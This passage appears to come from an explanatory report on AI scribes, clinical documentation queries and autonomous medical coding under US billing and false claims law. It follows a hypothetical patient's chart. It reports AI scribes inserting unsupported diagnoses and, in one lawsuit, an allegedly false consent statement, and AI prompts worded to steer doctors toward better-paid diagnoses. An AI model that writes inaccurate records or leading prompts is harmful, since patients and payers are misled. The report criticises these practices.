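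England has put more emphasis on the product. NHS England, which runs the health service there, issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. According to the Ontario auditor, the guidance directs hospitals and health professionals to use only systems registered as Class I medical devices with the UK medicines and devices regulator, and vendors must meet clinical requirements on accuracy. Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally declare for themselves that their devices comply. By contrast, one participant at the C.D. Howe meeting noted that scribes generally fall outside Canada's federal rules for medical devices.

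Registration and attestation address different failures, so a health system could require both. Registration may keep a badly made AI scribe out of clinics, but it can't show whether a doctor read a particular note. An attestation records the doctor's claim to have read it, regardless of how good the software is.

### A note that records consent

Some AI notes include a statement about the recording itself. In November 2025 a patient filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego. He alleges that Sharp used an AI scribe to record his appointment without his knowledge, but that the note stated he had been told about the recording and had consented. California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording.

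If the allegation is true, the sentence about consent is a fabrication, and the doctor was unusually well placed to catch it. A doctor may forget whether a patient mentioned fatigue, but should know whether he or she asks patients for permission to record. However, such a sentence probably looks the same in every note. If a template inserts it automatically, it will be wrong each time the doctor forgets to ask, and after a few hundred notes the doctor may no longer notice it.

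The note could still meet the formal parts of the federal hospital rule, with a legible entry and a dated signature from the right person. It would fail the CMS guidance, under which the signer verifies that the entry is accurate. In Texas, the answer would depend on whether the doctor used the scribe for diagnostic purposes, because a statement about consent is part of the record but is not diagnostic. An attestation would make the doctor's position worse, because the doctor would have both signed a false sentence and declared it accurate.

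The false sentence also does more damage than a missing one. If the note didn't mention consent, the hospital would have to find other evidence that the patient agreed. Instead, it has a signed record in its favor, and the patient has to persuade people that the record is wrong.

Hospitals can get consent in writing, so that proof of it doesn't depend on what a language model put in the note. Some states already require licensed professionals to obtain consent aloud on the recording and separately in writing before they use AI to record or transcribe therapy sessions, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care*, a law firm's advice to hospital lawyers. But a written form doesn't guarantee that the patient had a real choice. A participant at the C.D. Howe meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient had asked not to have an AI scribe.

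### Who is liable for a signed error

To prove malpractice over a wrong note, the patient generally has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. Suppose Mrs. Pruitt's next doctor reads in the note that her heart failure recently flared up, and so doubles her diuretic. She becomes dehydrated, faints and breaks a hip. She could argue that the admitting doctor was negligent in signing the note and the next doctor in relying on it, when four days of steady weights in the same chart were evidence against a flare-up.

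The admitting doctor's defense would depend partly on whether the doctor had read the draft. A careful reader can miss "acute on chronic" in a long note, and a jury might accept that a competent doctor could have missed it too. Signing without reading would be much harder to defend. Pointing out that software wrote the phrase is unlikely to help, since the doctor was at the bedside and adopted the note. Foley & Lardner says responsibility for the medical record "cannot be delegated to AI transcription tools."

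The hospital may be liable as well. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, although many doctors in US hospitals are independent contractors. A hospital can also be directly negligent, for instance if it gives doctors no time to check their drafts. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that advises healthcare organizations, predicts that liability will often depend on whether the organization defined the tool's role and required "meaningful human review" before the output entered the record. A court could disagree, but the prediction suggests that a review policy won't protect a hospital that makes the policy impossible to follow.

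AI scribes also create evidence that older ways of writing notes did not. A single visit can produce a recording, a transcript, a draft and system logs, and any of them may come up in a lawsuit. A transcript could show that Mrs. Pruitt's doctor called her pneumonia "acute". If the system logs how long a note was open, a record of four seconds would undermine any claim that the doctor reviewed it. Hospitals can save money by deleting this material early, but Foley & Lardner warns that they may have to preserve it once a legal hold applies. Deletion can also hurt a careful doctor by removing proof that the note matches what the patient said.

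A clinician's signature tends to help the vendor of an AI scribe if a patient sues, because the vendor can argue that its product only produced a draft, which the clinician was supposed to correct. Most vendor agreements also leave much of the responsibility for compliance with the hospital. A patient could try a product liability claim, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The hospital may have a contract claim if the scribe performs worse than the vendor promised.

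Vendors are also responsible for what they advertise. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarized patients' charts for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed that if it uses accuracy figures in marketing, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them.

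The case concerned consumer protection law, so the state did not have to show that a summary had injured a patient, and the settlement did not decide who pays if one does. The settlement is more useful to a hospital choosing a product. Error rates vary widely with how people count them, and a hospital that knows what the vendor counted as "severe" can judge how much checking its doctors still have to do.

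## AI prompts to clinicians and the check that a diagnosis is supported

After Mrs. Pruitt's doctor signed the note, the hospital could still have questioned the heart failure diagnosis before the bill went out. CDI specialists could have compared the note with her test results, drug orders and nursing records, and sent the doctor a query.

Coders may not make diagnoses, so the doctor has to name the condition. If a doctor treats a patient's low sodium without naming it as a condition, the coder can't put it on the claim. The coder can add it once the doctor answers a query with "hyponatremia," the medical term for low sodium, which can take a single click.

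A query must not lead the doctor toward a preferred diagnosis, because the hospital often earns more from one answer than from another. If it does, the diagnosis comes from whoever worded the query, even though the doctor's name is on it. Some doctors would welcome being led. In *Is a computer-generated nudge a query?*, Murphy, a former director of the Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists (ACDIS), recalls that harried physicians used to ask, "just tell me what to write."

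### What a compliant query contains

The current professional standard is ACDIS/AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), which came out in August and replaces all earlier editions. Close to 200 individuals and groups commented on the April draft (Hendren, *Note from the ACDIS Director*, 2026). The table gives the main tests, mostly with the standard's own examples.

| Part of the query | Compliant | Not compliant |
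|---|---|---|
| Title | "CDI provider query - respiratory status" | "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure" |
| Evidence | A heart rate of 120, with its location in the chart | "Tachycardia," which is an interpretation of that number |
| Answer options | Diagnoses that the evidence supports, plus "other" | High sodium, for a patient whose sodium is low |
| Layout | Plain text | Bold type or an arrow on one answer |
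| Payment | No mention | Any reference to payment, quality scores or avoiding a denial |

A hospital may use a yes/no query to ask about a diagnosis already in the record, but not to introduce a new one. It also may not keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. If a doctor rejects an automated suggestion, a specialist may not send the same question by hand unless new evidence has appeared.

The standard sets no minimum number of answers. One of its examples, for a patient on home oxygen, offers only "chronic respiratory failure" and "other explanation," and a hurried doctor will probably pick the diagnosis already spelled out. Dr. Erica Remer, a documentation consultant, describes a worse case in ICD10monitor's *Artificial Intelligence Documentation Prompts Must be Compliant, Too*. At a product demonstration, the software showed an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps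 out with each beat) of 25% and a dose of diuretic, and offered only one answer, acute systolic heart failure. Remer named three other diagnoses that fitted, including acute on chronic systolic heart failure. The evidence would also fit a patient like Mrs. Pruitt, whose heart always pumps weakly and who takes a diuretic every day.

### When an AI prompt is a query

Remer reports that companies developing real-time prompts resist calling them queries. ACDIS and AHIMA have long considered them queries, and AHIMA (2022) listed prompts, nudges and alerts among the possible names for a query. Under the 2026 standard, a message is a query if it presents a clinician with a specific diagnosis or documentation option for a specific patient's visit, whatever it is called. Software that only displays reference information is exempt, and hospitals should treat doubtful cases as queries.

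A prompt to "specify heart failure type" is a query because it asks the doctor to clarify one patient's record. Remer considers it compliant, since the doctor has already diagnosed heart failure and the software suggests no answer. Under the 2026 standard, the prompt would also have to show or link to the evidence.

A message reading "possible sepsis" is harder to classify. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Murphy points out that nobody would expect an alarm for it to arrive as a multiple-choice question. *Prospective Clinical Documentation Integrity (CDI) Reviews and Query/Alert Practice Best Standards* (Bundenthal, Burleson and colleagues, 2021) separates clinical alerts, which help clinicians decide on treatment, from documentation alerts, which aim to change what they write. The 2026 definition makes this distinction less clear, because a sepsis alarm names a specific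 diagnosis for a specific patient. A sensible way to classify the message is by what it prompts the doctor to do. It is a clinical alert if it prompts the doctor to examine the patient, and a query if it appears beside a button that adds sepsis to the note.

ACDIS/AHIMA hold people accountable for the wording of an AI prompt even if no person wrote it. The managers who run a hospital's query process are responsible for every query that reaches a clinician, and they shouldn't assume that a vendor's product complies with the query rules. Murphy notes that the clinician, not the tool, is liable for a misdiagnosis. He thinks technology companies that want their prompts exempt from the query rules should share that liability.

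The standard lets the managers choose between reviewing each prompt before it goes out and auditing prompts regularly afterward. If they choose audits, the doctor who answers still provides human review of the diagnosis, but the question may reach the doctor without anyone having checked its wording.

Bundenthal and colleagues were stricter about prompts drawn from a patient's earlier visits and called it vital that a CDI professional review them first. In their example, software detects a prescription for sildenafil and suggests pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs). A specialist reads the record and finds that the patient takes the drug for erectile dysfunction. An auditor could also find this error, but only if they picked that chart, and perhaps after the doctor had accepted the suggestion.

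Audits also depend on keeping the prompts. Remer asks where hospitals store alerts that disappear within moments. The 2026 standard requires hospitals to keep every query in the patient's record or in retrievable business records.

### Documented, valid or better paid

Software can easily merge three questions about a diagnosis: whether a clinician documented it, whether the patient has it, and whether it raises the payment.

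Federal law requires coders to follow CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). Under these guidelines, a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to assign the code, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. Coders should send a query if the documentation conflicts, but it is unclear whether four steady weights conflict with "acute on chronic." Mrs. Pruitt's coder could reasonably believe that the rule had been met.

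Clinical validation checks whether a patient had the diagnosed condition. According to RACmonitor's *Can Only a Clinician Perform Clinical Validation?*, the 2011 contract for auditors who look for improper Medicare payments described this as beyond the skills of a certified coder. A later version, CMS's *Statement of Work (SOW)* (2025), prohibits these auditors from performing clinical validation.

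Another Medicare reviewer, the contractor Livanta (2025), used practicing physicians to judge clinical validity when hospitals had adjusted a claim to a higher payment group. In an earlier newsletter, Livanta (2023) reported that hospitals had wrongly coded severe malnutrition in more than 12% of the reviewed cases that listed malnutrition. But in one year of reviews, Livanta approved 89% of the higher-paid claims.

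Bundenthal and colleagues describe record systems that show a payment category in parentheses beside some diagnoses in the list clinicians choose from. A clinician who recognizes the label knows that the diagnosis affects payment before deciding whether the patient has it, and payment should not influence that decision.

A product can mix these questions without labeling them. If a vendor designs it to find missing diagnoses that would raise payment, it may never flag a documented diagnosis that is wrong. Mrs. Pruitt's note already had the detail that such a tool looks for.

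### Two prompts for Mrs. Pruitt's doctor

Suppose the hospital's software did notice, before discharge, that little in her chart supported a flare-up. It could show her doctor this prompt:

> **Denial risk: acute heart failure**
>
> Patient short of breath with fluid overload, on diuretic. Please confirm acute on chronic systolic heart failure.
>
> [Yes] [Remind me later]

Nearly every phrase breaks the standard.

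| Words in the prompt | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Denial risk" | Tells the doctor that money is at stake |
| "acute heart failure" | Puts the preferred answer in the title |
| "short of breath" | True on arrival, but cites no source and leaves out the pneumonia |
| "with fluid overload" | An interpretation that her chart doesn't support |
| "on diuretic" | True, but leaves out that the dose never changed |
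| "Please confirm" | Asks for agreement instead of a clinical judgment |
| "Yes" and "Remind me later" | Give the doctor no way to disagree |

A compliant prompt could use the same chart:

> CDI query: cardiac status
>
> Admission note, day 1: "acute on chronic systolic heart failure"; shortness of breath.
>
> Chest X-ray report, day 1: "pneumonia."
>
> Nursing record, days 1 to 4: weight 68.1, 68.0, 68.2 and 68.1 kg; no ankle swelling.
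>
> Medication record, days 1 to 4: furosemide 40 mg by mouth daily. Home medication list: furosemide 40 mg by mouth daily.
>
> Based on your clinical judgment, please clarify the status of the patient's heart failure during this stay.
>
> - Acute on chronic systolic heart failure (please document supporting evidence)
> - Chronic systolic heart failure without an acute flare-up
> - Other (please specify)
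> - Unable to determine

"Cardiac status" names the subject without suggesting an answer. Quotation marks show which words come straight from the chart, and every finding has a source. The prompt gives the weights as numbers because "steady weight" would be an interpretation. It includes her shortness of breath, which could support a flare-up, because omitting it would steer the doctor toward "chronic." "Please clarify" leaves the conclusion open, and a doctor who chooses the first answer has to supply evidence for it.

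### What to look up in the chart

A reviewer also needs to know what separates a flare-up from stable disease. A checklist from a clinical trial, *Comparison of a one-time educational intervention to a teach-to-goal educational intervention*, is a useful starting point. It counts uncontrolled heart failure as definitely present on admission if the patient meets four criteria:

1. **Shortness of breath or swelling.** Mrs. Pruitt was short of breath, but pneumonia could explain that.
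2. **An objective sign of heart trouble.** This can be a newly discovered weak heartbeat, raised pressure in the neck veins, congestion on the X-ray or a high level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases. Her weak heartbeat isn't new, so the reviewer should look for a BNP result and check whether the X-ray report mentions congestion.
3. **A diuretic through a vein, or a higher dose by mouth.** She received neither.
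4. **A discharge diagnosis of heart failure.** She has one, but her chronic condition would satisfy this without any flare-up.

Since she doesn't meet the third criterion, a flare-up isn't definite by this list. The researchers wrote the list for a study, not as a rule for diagnosis, so a doctor could have good reasons to diagnose a flare-up that doesn't meet it. *Diagnosis of Acute Heart Failure in the Emergency Department* warns that physical examination findings are often not sensitive, so her ankles don't settle the question either. But if the BNP and X-ray were also unremarkable, "acute on chronic" should not stand unless her doctor can add something the chart leaves out.

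### How one AI error misleads the next check

Dr. Tarman Aziz, a documentation consultant, used a similar error in a workshop at AHIMA's 2025 conference, which he describes in the Journal of AHIMA. In his scenario, the doctor discharging a patient misuses an AI tool that helps write notes, and the progress note records the wrong type of heart failure. AI software then proposes incorrect codes and queries. A novice on the CDI team and a fairly experienced coding manager both misread these proposals, partly because of the error in the note, and the wrong diagnoses end up in the final coding.

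Aziz deliberately put the errors in the workshop's answer key, and some participants seemed surprised by them. The workshop was a teaching exercise, so it doesn't show how often hospital staff make this mistake. But a proposal based on a wrong note will match that note, as with Mrs. Pruitt's code.

Errors can also become more definite as they spread. Aziz warns that software can turn a list of possible causes of a kidney injury into one stated cause, which templates then copy from note to note. Later tools may treat a label such as "end-stage renal disease" as reliable simply because it is in the record.

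A reviewer can break this chain by tracing a phrase to its first appearance and comparing it with information that no language model wrote, such as weights, lab results and doses given. RACmonitor's *AI, Interoperability, and the New Reality of Documentation Integrity in 2026* recommends showing whether text came from a clinician, an AI tool or an earlier note, though no regulation requires this. Such labels would show that the phrase in Mrs. Pruitt's discharge summary came from the admission note, and that the scribe had put it there.

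### The case for automation

The best argument for using AI here is that it can read every chart, while CDI specialists have time for only some. Nobody checked whether the evidence in Mrs. Pruitt's chart supported her diagnosis. Even a mediocre program might have flagged the weights and the unchanged diuretic.

Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 charts contain an unsupported diagnosis. Specialists who read 400 charts at random and catch 80% of the errors would find about 16. Software that reads all 1,000 and catches only 60% would find 30. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 charts, the specialists would have about 78 flagged charts to read instead of 400. The specialists would probably find more than 16 on their own if they chose charts well, but the software could still find more than they do.

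A conference poster from ACDIS (2024) explains how software can combine the words "heart failure" with breathlessness, a BNP result and an ejection fraction to find a diagnosis that needs more detail. A hospital could use the same method to find diagnoses with too little evidence, but it would have to want to find them, even though some would reduce what it is paid.

Automation also spreads bad wording faster. A specialist who asks leading questions affects only the charts she reads, but a leading template can affect every patient with the condition. 3M, which used to sell such software, argued that the prompts teach doctors to record the right information from the start, but doctors could also learn which words make the prompts stop.

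### Where the duty to review comes from

The duty to review AI prompts comes mostly from professional standards. The coding guidelines are legally binding, but they require a documented diagnosis and don't require coders to validate it. ACDIS and AHIMA ask for more, but describe their standard as best practice and "not legally binding." The consulting firm Norwood (2026) knows of no court ruling that directly cites compliance with that standard, but believes earlier cases give technology companies reason to follow it.

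The standard still affects how claims are reviewed. Livanta (2023) summarized the previous edition for hospitals, and Livanta's physician reviewers judged whether queries were valid as well as diagnoses. ACDIS and AHIMA say that departing from the standard is not by itself a reason to deny a claim, but Murphy reports that leading queries have led to denials.

A hospital that sends a clinician an AI prompt that no one has read first therefore probably breaks no federal rule if the resulting diagnosis is right. The ethical duty to read prompts first is stronger, because patients never see them and can't object. If the diagnosis is wrong and the hospital bills for it, the hospital may be liable for a false claim. Investigators could then ask for the prompt, and the hospital would struggle to defend one that began with "Denial risk."

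## Medical coding and the law of false claims

Nobody sent Mrs. Pruitt's doctor a query, so the hospital billed for the flare-up in the signed note. At Medicare's rates, that error is worth about $3,700. If somebody finds the mistake, the hospital will normally have to repay the money. It could owe far more if the mistake came from software the hospital had reason to distrust but never checked.

### How a code sets the payment

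Medicare pays a fixed price for most hospital stays. Its software assigns each stay to a payment group based on the principal diagnosis, the secondary diagnoses, the procedures and a few facts about the patient, according to CMS. Each group has a relative weight, which ACDIS's *Q&A* describes as an estimate of the relative cost of the hospital's resources. Medicare pays twice as much for a stay in a group with a weight of 2 as for one in a group with a weight of 1. It multiplies the weight by a national base rate, adjusted for local labor costs and other factors (CMS, 2026).

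A secondary diagnosis can move the stay into a higher-weighted group. Medicare counts some of these diagnoses as complications or comorbidities (CCs) and the more serious ones as major complications or comorbidities (MCCs). Chronic systolic heart failure is a CC. Acute or worsening heart failure is an MCC, according to a consultancy's tip card, Brundage Group's *Key Major Complications/Comorbidities (MCCs) and Complications/Comorbidities (CCs) as classified by CMS* (2026). Under CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, some principal diagnoses cancel the effect of a particular CC or MCC, but a principal diagnosis of pneumonia doesn't cancel the effect of heart failure.

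Suppose Mrs. Pruitt had simple pneumonia and no other complications, and went home before the federal fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026. IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a summary from the Illinois hospital association, lists that year's base rates as $6,752.61 for operating costs and $524.15 for capital costs such as buildings, for a total of $7,276.76. The weights below are Medicare's for the same year, taken from Kentucky Medicaid's price list, *Inpatient Hospital*.

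| Heart failure on the claim | Payment group | Weight | Weight × $7,276.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pneumonia without a CC or MCC | 0.6285 | $4,573 |
| Chronic (I50.22) | Pneumonia with a CC | 0.8059 | $5,864 |
| Acute on chronic (I50.23) | Pneumonia with an MCC | 1.3144 | $9,565 |

In the table, the wrong code raises the payment by $3,700, or 63%. Hospitals also worry about omissions. If the draft had left out her heart failure altogether, the hospital would have lost $1,291 it was entitled to.

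Medicare's weights change every October. The rule CMS released in July sets the combined base rate for fiscal 2027 at $7,389.01, so the same error would be worth about $3,757 if the weights had stayed the same. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) lists the new weights and a correction notice from late September, so the figure for a stay today will differ somewhat.

Medicare also adjusts the payment for local wages. In an area with a wage index of 1.2, meaning wages 20% above the national average, the operating part of the payment rises by about 13%. The $3,700 is what traditional Medicare would have overpaid. Mrs. Pruitt has a private plan, and although many such plans use Medicare's payment groups, hers negotiates its rates, so its overpayment could be higher or lower.

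### How accurate AI coding is

Early language models were poor at medical coding. In a 2024 study, Ali Soroush and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave several models the official descriptions of codes and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 did best, but produced the exact ICD-10 diagnosis code only about a third of the time. The models had to produce the codes without looking them up, which is unreliable when there are tens of thousands of codes.

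Another Mount Sinai team let the models look up codes. In *Assessing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (2025), nine models were given physicians' notes from 500 emergency visits. Each model first described the diagnosis in words, then received ten similar official descriptions, along with how often each diagnosis occurs, and chose among them. Reviewers who didn't know where the codes came from preferred these codes to those from models without the look-up step, and in many cases to the codes the physicians had assigned. However, emergency physicians are not professional coders, and coding an emergency visit is much simpler than coding a four-day stay.

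In the newest commercial results, which concern hospital stays, Pennic reports that AKASA's autonomous product matched or exceeded expert human coders in blinded comparisons run by a third party. The tests covered the choice of payment group and principal diagnosis, the conditions that affect quality scores, and whether a condition was present on arrival. They included only the kinds of stay that make up 65% to 85% of a hospital's inpatient volume. They also compared the product only with human coders, who make mistakes and often disagree with each other.

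A tool can match expert coders and still get Mrs. Pruitt's claim wrong. An expert reading her signed note would probably have chosen I50.23 too, so a test that uses expert coders as its standard would mark the code correct. Such tests measure whether the code fits the record, so they can't detect an error the scribe introduced before coding began.

There is less evidence on people who code with AI's help. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare et al., 2025) reports a small randomized trial in which participants from Norwegian and Swedish hospitals coded some texts with an AI tool and others without it. The tool cut the time for complex texts by almost half but didn't significantly change the time for simple ones. Accuracy didn't improve significantly for either. The trial was probably too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but it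 is better evidence that the tool saves time on complex texts than that it helps catch errors. It also didn't measure how often coders reject wrong suggestions, which a hospital would need to know before relying on its coders as a safeguard.

### Autonomous coding and the confidence threshold

Autonomous coding products often use a confidence threshold to decide which claims can skip the human coder. The software scores each chart or code for how likely the coding is to be right. If the score is above a cutoff, the claim goes to billing. Otherwise, the chart goes to a coder.

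The cutoff determines how many errors the hospital sends out. In an invented example, software codes 1,000 charts. At a strict cutoff, 600 go straight to billing and 2% of them are wrong, so the hospital sends out 12 faulty claims. At a looser cutoff, 800 go straight to billing and 4% are wrong, for 32 faulty claims. The looser cutoff leaves coders 200 charts to review instead of 400, but the hospital sends out 20 more faulty claims. Any hospital that uses a cutoff is trading coders' work against faulty claims, whether or not it has calculated the numbers.

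The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the charts with a score of 95% are coded correctly. A hospital can test this by having coders recode some of the high-scoring charts without seeing the software's answers. It has to repeat the test, because a new version of the software or a change in how doctors write can change the calibration. AKASA tailors its models to each health system, according to Pennic. A model trained on a hospital's past codes may learn that hospital's coding habits, including the bad ones, and give the resulting codes high scores.

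Mrs. Pruitt's chart would probably get a high confidence score, because the signed note contains a standard phrase that corresponds exactly to I50.23 and the discharge summary repeats it. The score reflects how clearly the text points to a code, so human coders will mostly see vague or contradictory charts, while a clear but false statement passes through. A hospital could send every claim whose payment depends on a single MCC to a human coder, whatever its score. That rule would have caught her claim, provided the coder looked beyond the note.

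The main appeal of coding software is its speed. Pennic reports that staff shortages can leave accounts uncoded for three to four days after discharge. Software that codes the chart on the day of discharge gets the hospital paid sooner and gives its coders more time for difficult cases.

### What federal law requires

The legal case for checking codes has four steps:

1. No general federal rule appears to require a human coder.
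2. The hospital must still bill truthfully, and a wrong code can make a claim false.
3. The False Claims Act punishes a false claim only if the hospital submitted it knowingly.
4. "Knowingly" covers some kinds of not checking.

Federal rules specify which codes a hospital must use and how to choose them, but not who or what must do the choosing. The American Hospital Association writes that "human validation remains essential" to coding integrity and compliance, but the duty it describes is to ensure appropriate coding. State law, a contract with an insurer or a settlement with the government could still require a human coder.

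On the second step, a hospital that enrolls to bill Medicare electronically agrees to submit accurate, complete and truthful claims. A claim with the code I50.23 reports to the plan a flare-up that Mrs. Pruitt didn't have. The hospital could answer that the coding guidelines let a coder rely on the provider's diagnosis. That is a good defense of the coder but a weaker one of the hospital, because following a coding rule doesn't make the diagnosis true.

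The hospital might also argue that a diagnosis is an opinion, which isn't false just because another doctor disagrees. Federal appeals courts have split on this in hospice cases. In 2019 the Eleventh Circuit held that a reasonable disagreement between physicians is not enough to prove a claim false, and in 2020 the Third Circuit declined to follow it. But the argument applies only if a doctor actually held the opinion, and Mrs. Pruitt's doctor never believed that she had a flare-up.

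The falsehood also has to be material, which roughly means that it could affect payment. An error that adds $3,700 is.

The third step protects most honest mistakes. Under the False Claims Act, a person acts knowingly if they have actual knowledge that the information is false, or act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud, but ordinary carelessness isn't enough, so one wrong code that got past a decent checking system would lead only to a refund. The act can also cover claims to private Medicare Advantage plans like Mrs. Pruitt's, because the government provides the money.

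Hospitals take the act seriously because of its penalties. A court can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of at least $14,308 per claim at 2025 rates. If software miscoded chronic heart failure as a flare-up on 200 claims, and the government overpaid $3,700 on each, the loss would be $740,000. Triple that loss is $2.22 million, and the minimum penalties would add about $2.86 million. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, so a coder whose complaint went unanswered may sue the hospital.

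### When failing to check becomes reckless

The Supreme Court explained what state of mind the act requires in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Whistleblowers alleged that two supermarket chains had reported their ordinary retail drug prices to government health programs while selling the same drugs to many customers at a discount. The chains argued that the phrase "usual and customary" price was ambiguous and that their reading was reasonable. A lower court had accepted this as a defense even if the chains hadn't believed their own reading when they submitted the claims. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that liability depends on what the defendant actually believed.

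The Court said that people act with reckless disregard when they are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that their claims are false but submit them anyway. They act with deliberate ignorance when they are aware of a substantial risk that their claims are false and intentionally avoid finding out. The Court left open whether someone who was unaware of a risk can also be reckless if it was so obvious that they should have known about it.

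That open question matters for AI coding because a hospital could run software for years without checking its error rate. No court appears to have applied *SuperValu* to an autonomous coding system, so the right-hand column of this table is a prediction.

| What the hospital knew and did | Likely view of its state of mind |
|---|---|
| It tested the software, audits it regularly and missed one bad code | Honest mistake |
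| It relied on the vendor's figures and never tested the software | Careless; reckless only if the risk was obvious or someone had noticed it |
| Its coders reported that the software keeps adding "acute," and managers didn't look into it | Deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard |
| It stopped its audits because they kept lowering payments | Deliberate ignorance |
| An audit found many unsupported codes, and it kept billing without a fix | Reckless disregard, or actual knowledge for the codes it had identified |

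The second row is the difficult one. After *SuperValu*, a hospital's actual beliefs count, so it could say that it had no idea the software made mistakes. But few hospital executives could now say so convincingly, because vendors sell thresholds on the understanding that some charts are too uncertain to automate, and the AHA tells its members that human validation is essential. Leaving a system unaudited also looks worse the longer it runs and the more complaints arrive.

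Recklessness requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Knowing that some claims will be wrong isn't enough by itself, because human coders make errors too, and no hospital could bill under that standard. A 2% error rate would be fairly easy to justify if the errors split evenly between overpayment and underpayment and the hospital audited and repaired the system. It would be much harder to justify if nearly every error raised the payment and the hospital knew it.

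Government compliance guidance also encourages oversight but doesn't require it. The health department's inspector general issued voluntary General Compliance Program Guidance in November 2023, which recommends that organizations assess their risks and audit their claims. The Justice Department's instructions on corporate compliance programs, updated in September 2024, tell prosecutors to ask how a company monitors its AI and what baseline of human decision-making it uses to judge the results. A hospital that does none of this hasn't broken a rule, but it would have trouble persuading a prosecutor that it took the risk seriously.

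Under the 2016 revision of AHIMA's *Standards of Ethical Coding*, coders also have a professional duty to code accurately and completely and to refuse to take part in practices meant to misrepresent data. A coder who notices that the software keeps adding "acute" to chronic conditions therefore shouldn't just accept the codes. In autonomous coding, no coder sees the claim, so the ethical duty to the patient has to rest with the people who chose the software and set the cutoff.

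### The duty to return the money

Federal law requires anyone who has received a Medicare overpayment to report and return it within 60 days of identifying it. This duty covers overpayments received in the previous six years. Knowingly keeping the money past that deadline can violate the False Claims Act, even if the original claim was an honest error.

Until the end of 2024, CMS treated an overpayment in traditional Medicare as identified once the hospital had found and calculated it, or should have done so through reasonable diligence. Since January 2025, an overpayment has counted as identified when the hospital knowingly receives or keeps the money, and "knowingly" has the same meaning as in the False Claims Act. The hospital can suspend the deadline for returning the money for up to 180 days while it investigates in good faith whether related overpayments exist.

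If an auditor finds in a routine check that Mrs. Pruitt's code is wrong, the hospital owes back the difference. It also has reason to believe the software misreads "acute" in other notes. If it corrects her claim and looks no further, it is aware of a substantial risk that other claims are false and is choosing not to find out, which is close to the Court's description of deliberate ignorance. Since her plan is private, its contract with the hospital would probably govern the refund.

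An audit therefore creates obligations that a hospital wouldn't otherwise know it had, and the 2025 change probably reduced the pressure to look for errors. If a manager concludes that it is safer not to look, and writes that down or says it to a colleague who later sues, the decision becomes evidence of deliberate ignorance.

### The Kaiser settlement

In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and medical practices, would pay $556 million to settle allegations about Medicare Advantage diagnoses between 2009 and 2018. Medicare pays Medicare Advantage plans more for sicker members. The government alleged that Kaiser mined patients' past records for diagnoses it hadn't yet submitted, then urged doctors to add them to the notes of earlier visits, sometimes more than a year after the visit. It also alleged that the doctors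 hadn't considered or addressed many of these conditions at the visits, that Kaiser linked bonuses to its diagnosis targets, and that it ignored warnings from its own staff. The settlement resolved only allegations, and Kaiser did not admit liability.

The data mining in the case predates today's language models, and the false claims at issue came from a health plan rather than a hospital. But the process is familiar. Software found a possible diagnosis, a person received a prompt, and a doctor signed the result. On the government's account, a person had reviewed each diagnosis, but this didn't protect Kaiser because pressure to approve the diagnoses had made the review nominal. A hospital that answers questions about its coding software by pointing to a clinician's signature should expect the government to ask how often the clinician rejected the software's suggestions.

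### The dispute over coding intensity

Insurers say that AI has already raised their costs. In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, published an analysis of coding intensity, which is the number and seriousness of the diagnoses hospitals code for similar patients. It estimated that higher coding intensity added $942 million to its member plans' costs between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of that, roughly $650 million, came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). One such diagnosis was anemia after major bowel surgery. The association noted that a single laboratory value can produce this kind of diagnosis, which makes it easy for software to find, and said it found no matching change in treatment.

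Hospitals and vendors reject the conclusion. The AHA said the analysis "lacks the context needed to meaningfully assess" the tools' effects on quality, access or spending. Vendors say their products correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*). Razia Hashmi of the insurers' association, BCBSA, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding, or billing for more than the patient's condition justifies, more likely. Hashmi asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

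The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's earlier study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, gives a better view of the evidence. It covers plans with about 62 million members, whose inpatient costs rose about 9% per member from 2023 to 2024. HealthLeaders reports that the researchers attributed about 20% of that increase (about 1.8 percentage points) to coding intensity.

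The study looked closely at new mothers with anemia from blood loss. Among the 10% of hospitals where case complexity grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from roughly 4% in mid-2022 to more than 12% by early 2025, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *BCBS study*. Transfusions did not rise significantly at the hospitals with the biggest increases, DHInsights reports. The extra codes added about $22 million to maternity costs. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Costs* gives national estimates of roughly $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

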